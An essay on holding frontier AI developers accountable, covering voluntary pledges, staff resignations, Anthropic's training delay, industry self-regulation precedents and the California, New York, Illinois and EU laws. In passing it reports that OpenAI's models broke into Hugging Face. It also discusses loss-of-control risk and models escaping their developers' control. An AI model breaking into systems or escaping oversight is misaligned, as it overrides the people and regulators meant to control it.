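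Wildeford writes in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that companies that make public promises know that backsliding could bring public outrage and then legislation. Wildeford adds that this implicit threat works only while governments and the public pay attention. Google's record is an example. In 2018, employee protests against Project Maven, a military contract, led the company to announce that it would no longer develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It later dismissed employees who protested against a contract with Israel, and in 2025 it withdrew the pledge, citing competition and geopolitics.

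Customers put pressure on AI developers mainly over failures that harm the customers themselves, which they notice quickly. A bank whose AI model leaks its files will look for another supplier. But the bank has much less reason to switch over the risk that the same model might help a stranger make a biological weapon, and it has no good way to compare two developers on that risk.

Government buyers have more power, but they may use it for purposes other than accountability. In February 2026, the Department of War labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in a dispute over the limits the company set on military use of Claude. The department was punishing the company for restricting its product, so a developer that wants to keep its government contracts might conclude that it should impose fewer restrictions.

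### The resignations of autumn 2026

Employees know more than any other group about how a developer makes its decisions. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years working on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model) at OpenAI and then Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly", Coxon wrote in a post. *An Anthropic researcher quit over AI extinction risk* (Hopkins, 2026) reported that the post had 104 million views within a day. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

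David Robinson, who had written the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left the company a few weeks later. Robinson argued in The Atlantic that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. OpenAI answered that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Six days after Robinson's article appeared, OpenAI announced that it had fired the safety researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni.

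Within a week of Coxon's resignation, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called for slower improvement in AI capabilities. The essay committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly an employee's access who check whether the company follows its own safety practices. The resignation may have affected the timing or the tone, but Anthropic was already moving in that direction. Before the resignation, it had promised to say more about pacing "in the coming weeks", in a post quoted by Fortune (2026) on 2 September. The essay also gives two reasons other than the resignation: AI had sped up AI research since the summer, and OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face.

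The influence of employees who stayed seems easier to trace. In July, 1,386 people at frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. Anthropic cited the statement when it promised to say more. But some of Anthropic's senior leaders had also signed it, so staff and management may have agreed, with little pressure from either on the other.

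Recruitment could work the same way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies then became more interested in the practice. This is plausible, since good researchers are scarce and companies compete hard for them, but it is an executive's account of how his own strategy worked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they want the job, which would give rival companies a false impression of how much it matters to recruits.

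Resignations can also weaken the pressure from inside the company. If the most worried employees leave, those who remain are, on average, less likely to object next time.

### The statement before Anthropic's share sale

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety and a group of prominent people published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company", and accuses the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and of using its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public.

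The signatories disagree about a great deal. They include the Nobel laureate economist Oliver Hart and Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf. Nate Soares, who runs an institute that warns against building superintelligence, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, better known online as Beff Jezos, who campaigns for faster AI development. The range of signatories makes the statement harder to dismiss as one faction's grievance, but it also makes the demand less clear, because the statement objects both to weakened safety pledges and to lobbying for "self-serving regulation". If Anthropic supported stricter laws, it could please some signatories but would annoy others.

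The share sale went ahead and raised $81 billion, the largest amount on record. According to Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, more than 100 protesters, including Coxon, gathered outside the company's headquarters on the first day of trading, and Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion by the end of that day. The shares fell below their $83 offer price the following week but soon recovered, and nobody has shown that the statement contributed to the fall.

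A statement published one day before trading had little time to influence the sale. But investors also had a prospectus with 93 pages of risks, including the possibility of catastrophe, and they bought the shares. An investor can believe such a warning and still expect to make money, since most of the harm in a catastrophe would fall on other people. More disclosure will not lead shareholders to hold a company accountable for public safety unless unsafe conduct also threatens their returns.

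The statement may have done more damage among people whose good opinion Anthropic had relied on. Nolan quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, saying that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". Anthropic replied that it remained true to its vision of building systems that put safety and humans at the centre. If researchers who hold this view refuse to work there, their absence will hurt the company, though the effects may take years to show.

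### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. The company will wait longer if it is not satisfied by then. He wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on improving later ones.

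The company gave something up by taking these steps. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Constantin reports that the pause in releases delayed some launches. In February, the company had dropped its promise to pause, so no published commitment required the delay.

The wait would probably delay dangerous AI only slightly. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used a forecasting model to estimate that the pretraining delay would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, because the company's other research continues in the meantime. He thinks this is a slight underestimate. The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if the company kept it up as AI took over AI research, and Lifland expects full automation of that research would then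 arrive about two weeks later. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14 days hopelessly inadequate, and Amodei himself wants a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on the day it announced the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A single day's price movement can have many causes, but this one gives other developers little reason to fear that a short delay will ruin them.

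It is uncertain whether outside pressure caused the delay. The resignations, the employees' statement and the public criticism all came before it, and a company that dozens of prominent people had just called unsafe had an obvious motive to look careful. But Amodei had argued for pacing since September, and training was due to begin in November, so the company may well have decided on the delay before the critics published their statement. Amodei presents the voluntary steps as a demonstration of the law he wants Congress to pass.

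In the terms used earlier, Anthropic behaved responsibly without being accountable to anyone for the decision. No outside body could have ordered the delay, and none can extend it now. Adler made a similar point to Fortune about earlier slowdowns, after OpenAI paused some of its training because of the Hugging Face breach. He asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

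### What a threat of legislation is worth

Companies sometimes volunteer because they expect a law if they don't. Economists developed the theory of such bargains for pollution, and the standard treatment is Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*. In their model, a regulator offers a company an agreement to cut pollution. If the company refuses, the legislature may or may not impose a law. The company accepts if the agreement costs it no more than the law would cost on average:

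voluntary cost ≤ probability of the law × cost of the law

Suppose a safety law would cost a developer $100 million. If the developer thinks the law has a 30% chance of passing, it will spend up to $30 million on voluntary effort. If the chance falls to 5%, it will spend only up to $5 million. An election that makes the law less likely to pass can therefore cause voluntary effort to collapse, even though the proposed law and the danger haven't changed.

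The $30 million is a ceiling, and the actual amount depends on bargaining power. Voluntary measures are often cheaper than legal ones because the developer can choose how to carry them out. Suppose it can achieve for 60 cents what would take a dollar under the law. To the government, a 30% chance of the law is worth $30 million of legally required protection, which the developer can match for $18 million. Any agreement that costs the developer between $18 million and $30 million therefore leaves neither side worse off. If the developer dictates the terms, it will pay $18 million and the public will get no more protection than it could have expected from the legislature. If the government dictates them, the developer will pay $30 million, which buys as much protection as $50 million spent under the law.

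A company should be willing to volunteer less when a law becomes less likely. This may have contributed to Anthropic's decision in February to give up its promise to pause, since one of its lesser reasons was that the political climate had turned against regulation. However, one company's decision cannot confirm the model.

Voluntary effort can also change the probability of a law. Suppose the developer spends $10 million on highly visible safety work, and this reassures legislators so much that the probability drops from 30% to 15%. The developer's expected cost falls from $30 million to $25 million, made up of the $10 million and a 15% chance of paying $100 million. Expected spending on safety also falls by $5 million, so the public loses if a voluntary dollar protects people no better than a legally required one. If a voluntary dollar protects people better, as in the earlier example,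 the public gains slightly. The public does worst when the work reassures legislators more than it protects people.

Voluntary engagement can also make legislation easier to pass. Wildeford argues that a practice companies have already tried is easier to write into law because legislators can see that it works, and the CSIS findings on state bills also suggest this. Amodei apparently hopes this will happen. Segerson and Miceli's model assumes that a company would pay to avoid a law, so it does not fit a company that wants one.

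*Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) points out that governments may turn to voluntary programmes because political opposition has blocked anything stronger. On this view, a voluntary agreement can be a sign that the threat of stronger measures was weak. This explanation fits the White House accord at least as well as the bargaining explanation does, since the administration behind it had mostly worked to remove AI regulation.

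The threat also usually applies to a whole industry, which tempts each company to let the others do the work. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, found that some companies still have reason to take part. Suppose six developers each face an expected cost of $30 million from a law, and legislators will hold off as long as three developers spend $20 million each. The three that spend the money save $10 million each, and none of them will quit if quitting would bring the threat back. The other three save $30 million each by doing nothing. An industry can therefore have a stable voluntary programme that the least careful companies never join.

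### Chemicals

In 1984 a leak of methyl isocyanate from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry responded with Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, plant safety and emergency planning that its trade association required members to adopt. Nash, who surveyed such programmes for the National Academies, found that trade associations adopt environmental codes where the public sees an industry as unsafe or untrustworthy.

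In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) tested whether the programme worked by following about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Their data came from the Toxics Release Inventory, a public record of the toxic chemical releases that American plants must report by law. They compared members with non-members, allowing for company size and the kind of chemicals made. Heavier polluters were more likely to belong. The industry as a whole became cleaner, but members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions, because companies can join for the reputation without doing the work.

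Because companies chose whether to join, some unmeasured difference between members and non-members could explain part of the result. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) later tried to correct for this and found a worse result, estimating that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

The association later tightened the rules. Its representative told the Duke Chronicle (2002) that it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. According to Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King has since said that the research helped bring about improvements. This suggests that published evidence of failure can be a useful penalty.

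Like the chemical companies after Bhopal, AI developers face public distrust and have made shared promises that carry no sanctions. The membership pattern may differ, since members of the Frontier Model Forum scored better on the White House commitments than other signatories did. More importantly, King and Lenox could expose the weakness of the chemical industry's programme only because a law required every plant, inside or outside the programme, to report the same figures to an inventory each year. No comparable record exists for AI, so a programme could achieve nothing for a long time without anyone detecting it.

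### Nuclear power

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. The institute sends teams of experienced operators to each plant, usually for a couple of weeks every two years or so, and grades what they find. It keeps the grades from the public but presents them to the heads of all the utilities at a private annual meeting. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how effective it could be to embarrass executives in front of their colleagues. The title refers to the utilities' belief that another accident at any plant could end the whole industry.

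According to the institute's own figures, a typical American reactor had about seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year in the early 1980s and none in a typical year by the late 2000s. This is a large improvement, but there is no comparison group, because every nuclear utility belonged to the institute. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, also tightened its rules over the same period, and operators gained experience.

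Private criticism of the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania achieved much more once the regulator had closed it. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, had criticised the plant for years without much success. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut it down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then sent the utility's board a damning assessment of the company's management, and its two top executives soon left.

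Robinson has called for AI companies to operate with the rigour of a nuclear plant, and Amodei wrote that every developer should act as if the Hugging Face breach had happened to it, which is close to the utilities' reasoning. Embedded evaluators would also resemble the institute's visiting teams. But most American utilities then had regional monopolies, so a company lost nothing by teaching another how to run a reactor safely. AI developers compete for the same customers and researchers, and antitrust law limits what they can agree among themselves. Another reason nuclear utilities needed the institute's approval was that their mutual insurer required membership. Anthropic has warned that the insurance industry might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe, which makes insurers less likely to require something similar of AI developers.

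### European cars

In July 1998 the European carmakers' association promised to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of its members' new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008, about a quarter below the 1995 level. The European Commission had made clear that it would propose a law if the industry failed. Japanese and Korean manufacturers made similar promises for 2009.

This was a much better promise than most AI commitments because it had one number, one date and official monitoring every year. The industry still missed the target, with average emissions from new cars falling from about 186 grams in 1995 to about 154 in 2008. The agreement set the target for the association as a whole and did not divide it among the companies, so each could sell heavier and more powerful cars and hope that others would make up the difference.

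The Commission announced in 2007 that it would legislate, and the European Union adopted a regulation in 2009. The regulation gave each manufacturer its own target, with an overall average of 130 grams by 2015, and charged manufacturers for every gram above the limit on every car sold. The average reached about 127 grams in 2013 and 120 in 2015. Measured emissions fell by about 2.5 grams a year between 1995 and 2008, and by almost 5 a year from then until 2015.

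That comparison somewhat overstates what the regulation achieved. Fuel prices, car taxes and the recession also affected what people bought, and manufacturers got better at scoring well on the official laboratory test. By the mid-2010s, new cars emitted roughly 40% more on the road than in the laboratory. AI developers could similarly learn to score well on an official safety test.

The accord of September 2026 resembles the carmakers' promise in that several competing companies made it together and a law could replace it. But a legislature that wanted to set developers a numerical limit would first need a way to measure AI risk, and nobody has a measure as simple as grams per kilometre. The Europeans could also wait ten years before changing course, because an extra decade of moderately high emissions did gradual damage. A voluntary AI agreement that failed for ten years could allow far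 more harm.

### When self-regulation is more than symbolic

Jodi Short and Michael Toffel looked for the conditions under which companies carry out such promises in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010). They studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. An Environmental Protection Agency programme let facilities report their own violations and commit to policing themselves in return for lower penalties. Short and Toffel checked whether facilities that made this commitment later complied better with the law and had fewer accidental releases.

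Facilities were more likely to follow through on their commitments to self-regulate when regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily. They were less likely to if they had made the commitment under an explicit threat of sanctions or already had a poor compliance record. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can add to ordinary enforcement but cannot replace it.

The finding about threats complicates Segerson and Miceli's theory, because a threat may persuade companies to sign, but those that sign under threat may do the least afterwards. The two studies concern different threats, since Segerson and Miceli consider a threat to every company a new law would cover, while Short and Toffel consider one aimed at a particular facility. The export controls on Anthropic were closer to the second kind. Developers that offered officials early access to their models in the following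 weeks may have been sincere, but the experience of American factories is a reason to check whether they continue once officials lose interest.

AI developers mostly lack heavy inspection. Embedded evaluators could provide some of it at Anthropic, which invited them in. Short and Toffel's results suggest that the effect would be stronger if Anthropic's competitors had embedded evaluators too. The companies with the worst safety records most need watching but have the least reason to volunteer.

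## What binding law adds

A law covers careless developers as well as those that volunteer. California's legislature gave roughly this reason for passing SB 53. It acknowledged that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but found that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient" to protect the public. New York, Illinois and the European Union have also passed laws on powerful AI models, and the four laws give officials quite different powers.

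### Who has to do what

SB 53's full duties fall on companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Smaller developers of such models have some of the same duties, but *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), as archived by AGORA, sets penalties only for large developers. Because a threshold based on computing power can miss a capable model that a company trained efficiently, a state department must advise each year from January 2027 on whether to update the definitions.

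New York's RAISE Act originally differed from California's SB 53 in its definitions, duties and penalties. An amendment signed in March 2026 brought it into line with the California law, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) calls the remaining differences "minor but meaningful". Illinois followed the same template in July 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), but it also became the first state to require annual independent audits.

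The EU's AI Act covers every general-purpose model offered in the European Union, wherever the company is based. It adds duties for models that pose a "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses one. Companies can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice. The code is not binding, as the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* explains. But a company that refuses to sign it, as Meta did, must still obey the act and show its compliance in some other way.

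| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits and some other duties from January 2028 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| Who has the full duties | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with revenue over $500 million | Nearly the same | The same | Providers of general-purpose models above about 10²⁵ operations |
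| What the company publishes | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | Much the same | The same, plus a redacted audit report | A summary of its training data |
| What it tells officials | Serious incidents within 15 days; risks from internal use, normally every three months | Serious incidents within 72 hours | Serious incidents within 72 hours; risks from internal use | Serious incidents, within 2 to 15 days under the code; under the code, also its framework and a report on each model |
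| Who can ask questions | The attorney general | The attorney general and a new office in the Department of Financial Services | The attorney general, the emergency management agency and the auditor | The AI Office, which can also test models |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

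The state laws address catastrophes. California defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A chatbot that harms its users one at a time falls outside this definition. CSIS notes that European law covers more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of people's rights.

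The Illinois audit resembles the one in the White House accord but is legally binding. The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* published before final passage requires that the auditor see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the result. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. However, in this version even state officials receive a redacted copy. The developer also still chooses and pays its auditor, and the bill requires neither the random assignment nor the repeat measurements that made auditors more honest in Gujarat.

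### How large the penalties are

A developer with $30 billion in annual revenue takes in about $3.4 million an hour.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Share of annual revenue | Time needed to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1 million | 0.003% | 18 minutes |
| New York or Illinois, repeat violation | $3 million | 0.01% | 53 minutes |
| European Union | $900 million | 3% | 11 days |

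The company could owe as much for one violation in Europe as for 900 in California, even if each California violation drew the maximum fine. The maximum European fine is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million figure matters only for companies with less than €500 million in turnover.

Paying the Californian fine could easily cost less than complying. Suppose a safety assessment would delay a new model by a week, and the model will raise the company's annual revenue of $30 billion by 2%. The delay would cost $30 billion × 0.02 ÷ 52, or about $11.5 million. A company that cared only about money would skip the assessment and pay the $1 million fine, even if it were certain to be caught. In Europe, where the maximum fine would be $900 million, it would skip the assessment only if it thought the chance of that fine was below about 1.3% (11.5 ÷ 900).

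Regulators rarely impose the maximum fine, so the European figure exaggerates the likely difference. In California, a court finding that a developer ignored its own safety rules may also worry the company more than a $1 million fine, because customers, investors and people suing it could all use the finding.

### Trust but verify

American lawmakers have mostly left the companies to write their own rules. SB 53 lists ten subjects that a framework must address, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the security of model weights and the use of models inside the company. The developer has to describe how it approaches each subject, and it picks the thresholds itself. The law then requires the developer to follow the framework it has published.

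*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report led by Scott Singer for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, explains the reasoning behind California's SB 53. Lawmakers who act early may lock in rules that do not work, while those who wait may leave the public exposed. SB 53 therefore relies on the companies, which have most of the expertise, to design the safeguards and disclose their evidence, and on public bodies to check what they say. The report calls the law "a critical first step", and says that California still needs better ways to evaluate models and more information about serious incidents. One of the report's 13 authors has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the state agency that receives the incident reports, and an adviser to the project has joined OpenAI.

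The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, also supports this approach. Its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three state laws, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Brookings, another think tank, observes that much of SB 53 codifies practices the major companies already claim to follow. That makes the law easy to comply with, but companies can no longer drop those practices when they become inconvenient.

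SB 53 lets a developer weaken its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and no state official had to approve the change. SB 53 also doesn't prohibit the release of a dangerous model unless the developer's own framework does. The law therefore adds a duty to report and a possible penalty, but the company can still change the standard it is held to on its own.

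Verification is the weaker part of California's SB 53. The law gives officials no power to inspect a model and does not require outside testing. Legislators added a requirement for third-party evaluation in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote, according to CSIS. Companies send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, but they write the summaries themselves and can propose their own schedule. The attorney general can demand documents under general investigative powers, but someone first has to suspect that something is wrong.

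Such suspicions are most likely to come from employees. When staff who work on serious safety risks report a substantial danger or a violation to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues, the law bars developers from punishing them for it. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. The law does not protect reports to private evaluators, so an OpenAI researcher who took a concern to METR would have had to rely on other laws for protection.

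In Europe, the law itself sets a standard. The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate that risk and to protect the models adequately against theft. A company could follow its own framework and still break the law if the framework was too weak. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, can demand documents, test a model and restrict its sale. On paper, this meets all six conditions for accountability. But the act's terms are broad, and the code lets companies propose how much risk is acceptable. The office would have to show that a company had accepted too much risk, and no European court has yet ruled on that question.

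### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

In September 2026 the Midas Project, the watchdog that graded the Seoul signatories, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to meet the law's requirements. In it, the company said it would assess each new model for four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It would assign the model a tier from one to three for each risk and choose safeguards based on the tier. The same four risks appear in the European code, so OpenAI seems to have written one document for both sets of rules.

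OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that none of the system cards gave a tier for any of the four risks. OpenAI instead reported evaluations under its older Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra "critical" for cyber risk, the framework's highest level. The Midas Project says the older framework has no assessment for loss of control.

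OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" it had complied. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explained how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements". On this reading, the tiers describe work that OpenAI already does under another name. This is a reasonable defence for cyberattacks and weapons, since the system cards assess those risks. It is much weaker for loss of control if the Midas Project is right that the older framework does not assess that risk.

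SB 53 makes it harder for OpenAI to defend the lack of a published risk tier for loss of control. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of the catastrophic risk assessments it carried out under its framework, along with the results. If OpenAI assigned a tier for loss of control and kept it private, it has to explain why the published summary left it out. If it assigned no tier, it has to explain how it followed a framework that promised one. Companies may redact sensitive details, but they must normally describe what kind of information they removed and why. This publication requirement does not cover manipulation, which is outside California's definition of catastrophic risk, although OpenAI would still have to follow its own framework there.

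A court might count one violation for each model or one for each missing tier. Under the second count, three models missing four tiers each would amount to twelve violations. The maximum fine would be $12 million, or 0.04% of revenue for a company that takes in $30 billion.

In an earlier dispute, the Midas Project alleged in February that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required for models with high cyber risk. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also act independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026). When a company interprets an unclear passage in rules it wrote itself, outsiders need a regulator or a court to decide whether the interpretation is right.

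By early December 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had announced no finding on the allegation about the risk tiers and no penalty. His office says it is monitoring the industry's compliance with Californian law in general, so it may be looking into the matter privately. Because of SB 53, the Midas Project can accuse OpenAI of breaking the law and not just a promise, but only the attorney general can take that accusation to court.

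### How general law can bind a voluntary statement

Some older laws apply to developers' voluntary promises. SB 53 adds to this protection directly by prohibiting developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Even a statement in an interview or blog post could violate this ban, unless it was reasonable and made in good faith.

American consumer law has long prohibited deceptive business practices. Websites began publishing privacy policies in the 1990s, mostly without being legally required to, and the Federal Trade Commission treated breaking those policies as deception. Facebook settled such a case in 2012 by accepting an order on how it handled users' data, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. A safety framework could become enforceable in the same way. But the commission would normally have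 to show that a statement was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to them. This is easier to show for a claim that a chatbot is safe for children than for a promise to the White House about model weights.

State attorneys general are already using these laws against OpenAI. Florida sued the company and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026, claiming that they had concealed serious risks of ChatGPT (Associated Press, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*, 2026). The state relies on its law against deceptive and unfair trade practices and wants to hold Altman personally liable (Faegre Drinker, 2026). California sued on 16 November over the Hugging Face breach. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (California Attorney General's Office) cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws and alleges that OpenAI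 falsely assured the public that it kept its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. The courts have not ruled on either state's claims.

California's older unfair competition law may be more expensive to break than SB 53. The maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation, but one misleading campaign can contain many violations. In 2022, an appeals court upheld penalties of $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of about 240,000 violations.

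Under securities law, investors can sue over misleading statements outside a prospectus too. Before an explosion killed 29 of its miners in 2010, the American coal company Massey Energy had told shareholders that it put safety first. Shareholders sued, and the company's new owner later agreed to pay $265 million to settle. Anthropic's public statements about safety carry a similar risk now that anyone can buy its shares. However, judges often dismiss claims based on vague assurances, so a company takes less risk by saying "we take safety seriously" than by saying "we test every model before release".

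Under negligence law, an injured person must show that the company owed them reasonable care, failed to take it and thereby caused the injury. A voluntary framework can help the injured person show that the company knew about a risk and had a practical way to reduce it. Companies cannot always defend themselves by showing that their competitors were equally careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a court held a tugboat owner liable for not carrying radios that would have warned of a storm, although most tugs did not have them. Causation would be a serious obstacle in many AI cases. If a criminal used several models and a textbook to make a weapon, the victims might never be able to prove which one made the weapon possible.

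A public pledge is rarely a contract, because nobody gives the company anything in return. Governments can create a contract by bargaining over something the company wants. In 2025 OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to oppose its restructuring plan. California's attorney general said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the state had "secured concessions" to ensure that safety would be a priority. Delaware's attorney general announced terms under which a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation can halt a model's release. OpenAI cannot drop these terms as easily as an ordinary pledge, but only the officials who negotiated them can readily enforce them.

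All of these laws are hardest on companies that make specific statements. A developer that promises nothing is hard to sue for deception, and a plaintiff suing it for negligence has fewer statements to use as evidence. General law on its own gives companies a reason to say little about safety. SB 53 partly corrects this because large developers can no longer stay silent, though they can still be vague.

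### Enforcement so far

No company is known to have paid a penalty under any of the three state laws. Two of them have yet to take effect, and SB 53 has been in force for less than a year. California's first public summaries of incident reports and whistleblower complaints are due in January 2027 and will omit the companies' names.

In August 2026, attorneys general from several states questioned OpenAI about the Hugging Face breach in a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026). California opened a formal investigation that month and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The lawsuit followed about seven weeks later. A company cannot simply decline a subpoena, and a voluntary process has no equivalent. OpenAI itself asked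 California to strengthen SB 53 after the breach (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026).

The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, after companies had been given a year to prepare. A company can now be fined just for refusing to answer a request for information, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models*. The office sent its first requests on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. Mätzler, who represents AI companies before the office, had found it very cooperative during the first year. The requests suggest that the office expects companies to have already prepared their documentation and either signed the code or found another way to comply, Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

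The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. It had announced no fines by early December, but that is too soon to judge it, since European investigations of large technology companies often take years. The office is already operating as a regulator. It has staff, has begun asking questions and can punish a company that does not answer.

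### Federal efforts to override the states

American states may lose much of their power to regulate AI. Under the Constitution, Congress can override state laws, a power known as pre-emption. In 2025, Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1.

The president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so President Trump tried to pressure the states instead. An order in December 2025 created a task force to challenge their AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding. Colorado, Utah and Texas repealed or narrowed legislation partly because of the order, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, but it did not stop the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. In June 2026, Levy found in *Trump tried to block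 state AI regulations* that states were passing more AI laws while Congress had stalled. The states' new bills were narrower than those governors had earlier rejected.

The most serious federal proposal is the Great American AI Act, a draft bill that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. Its rules for frontier models closely follow those of the three states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. It would bar states from enforcing their own rules on the development of AI models for three years after it became law. Nobody had formally introduced the bill in Congress by early December.

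Companies have a fair argument for a single national law. A developer that files nearly identical reports in three states spends time on paperwork that makes nobody safer, and every state could eventually set different requirements. The states have anticipated some of this, and all three laws let developers meet certain duties by complying with equivalent federal standards, as Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) describes. California allows this only for incident reporting. The Illinois bill would accept a federal standard only if that standard also required independent audits.

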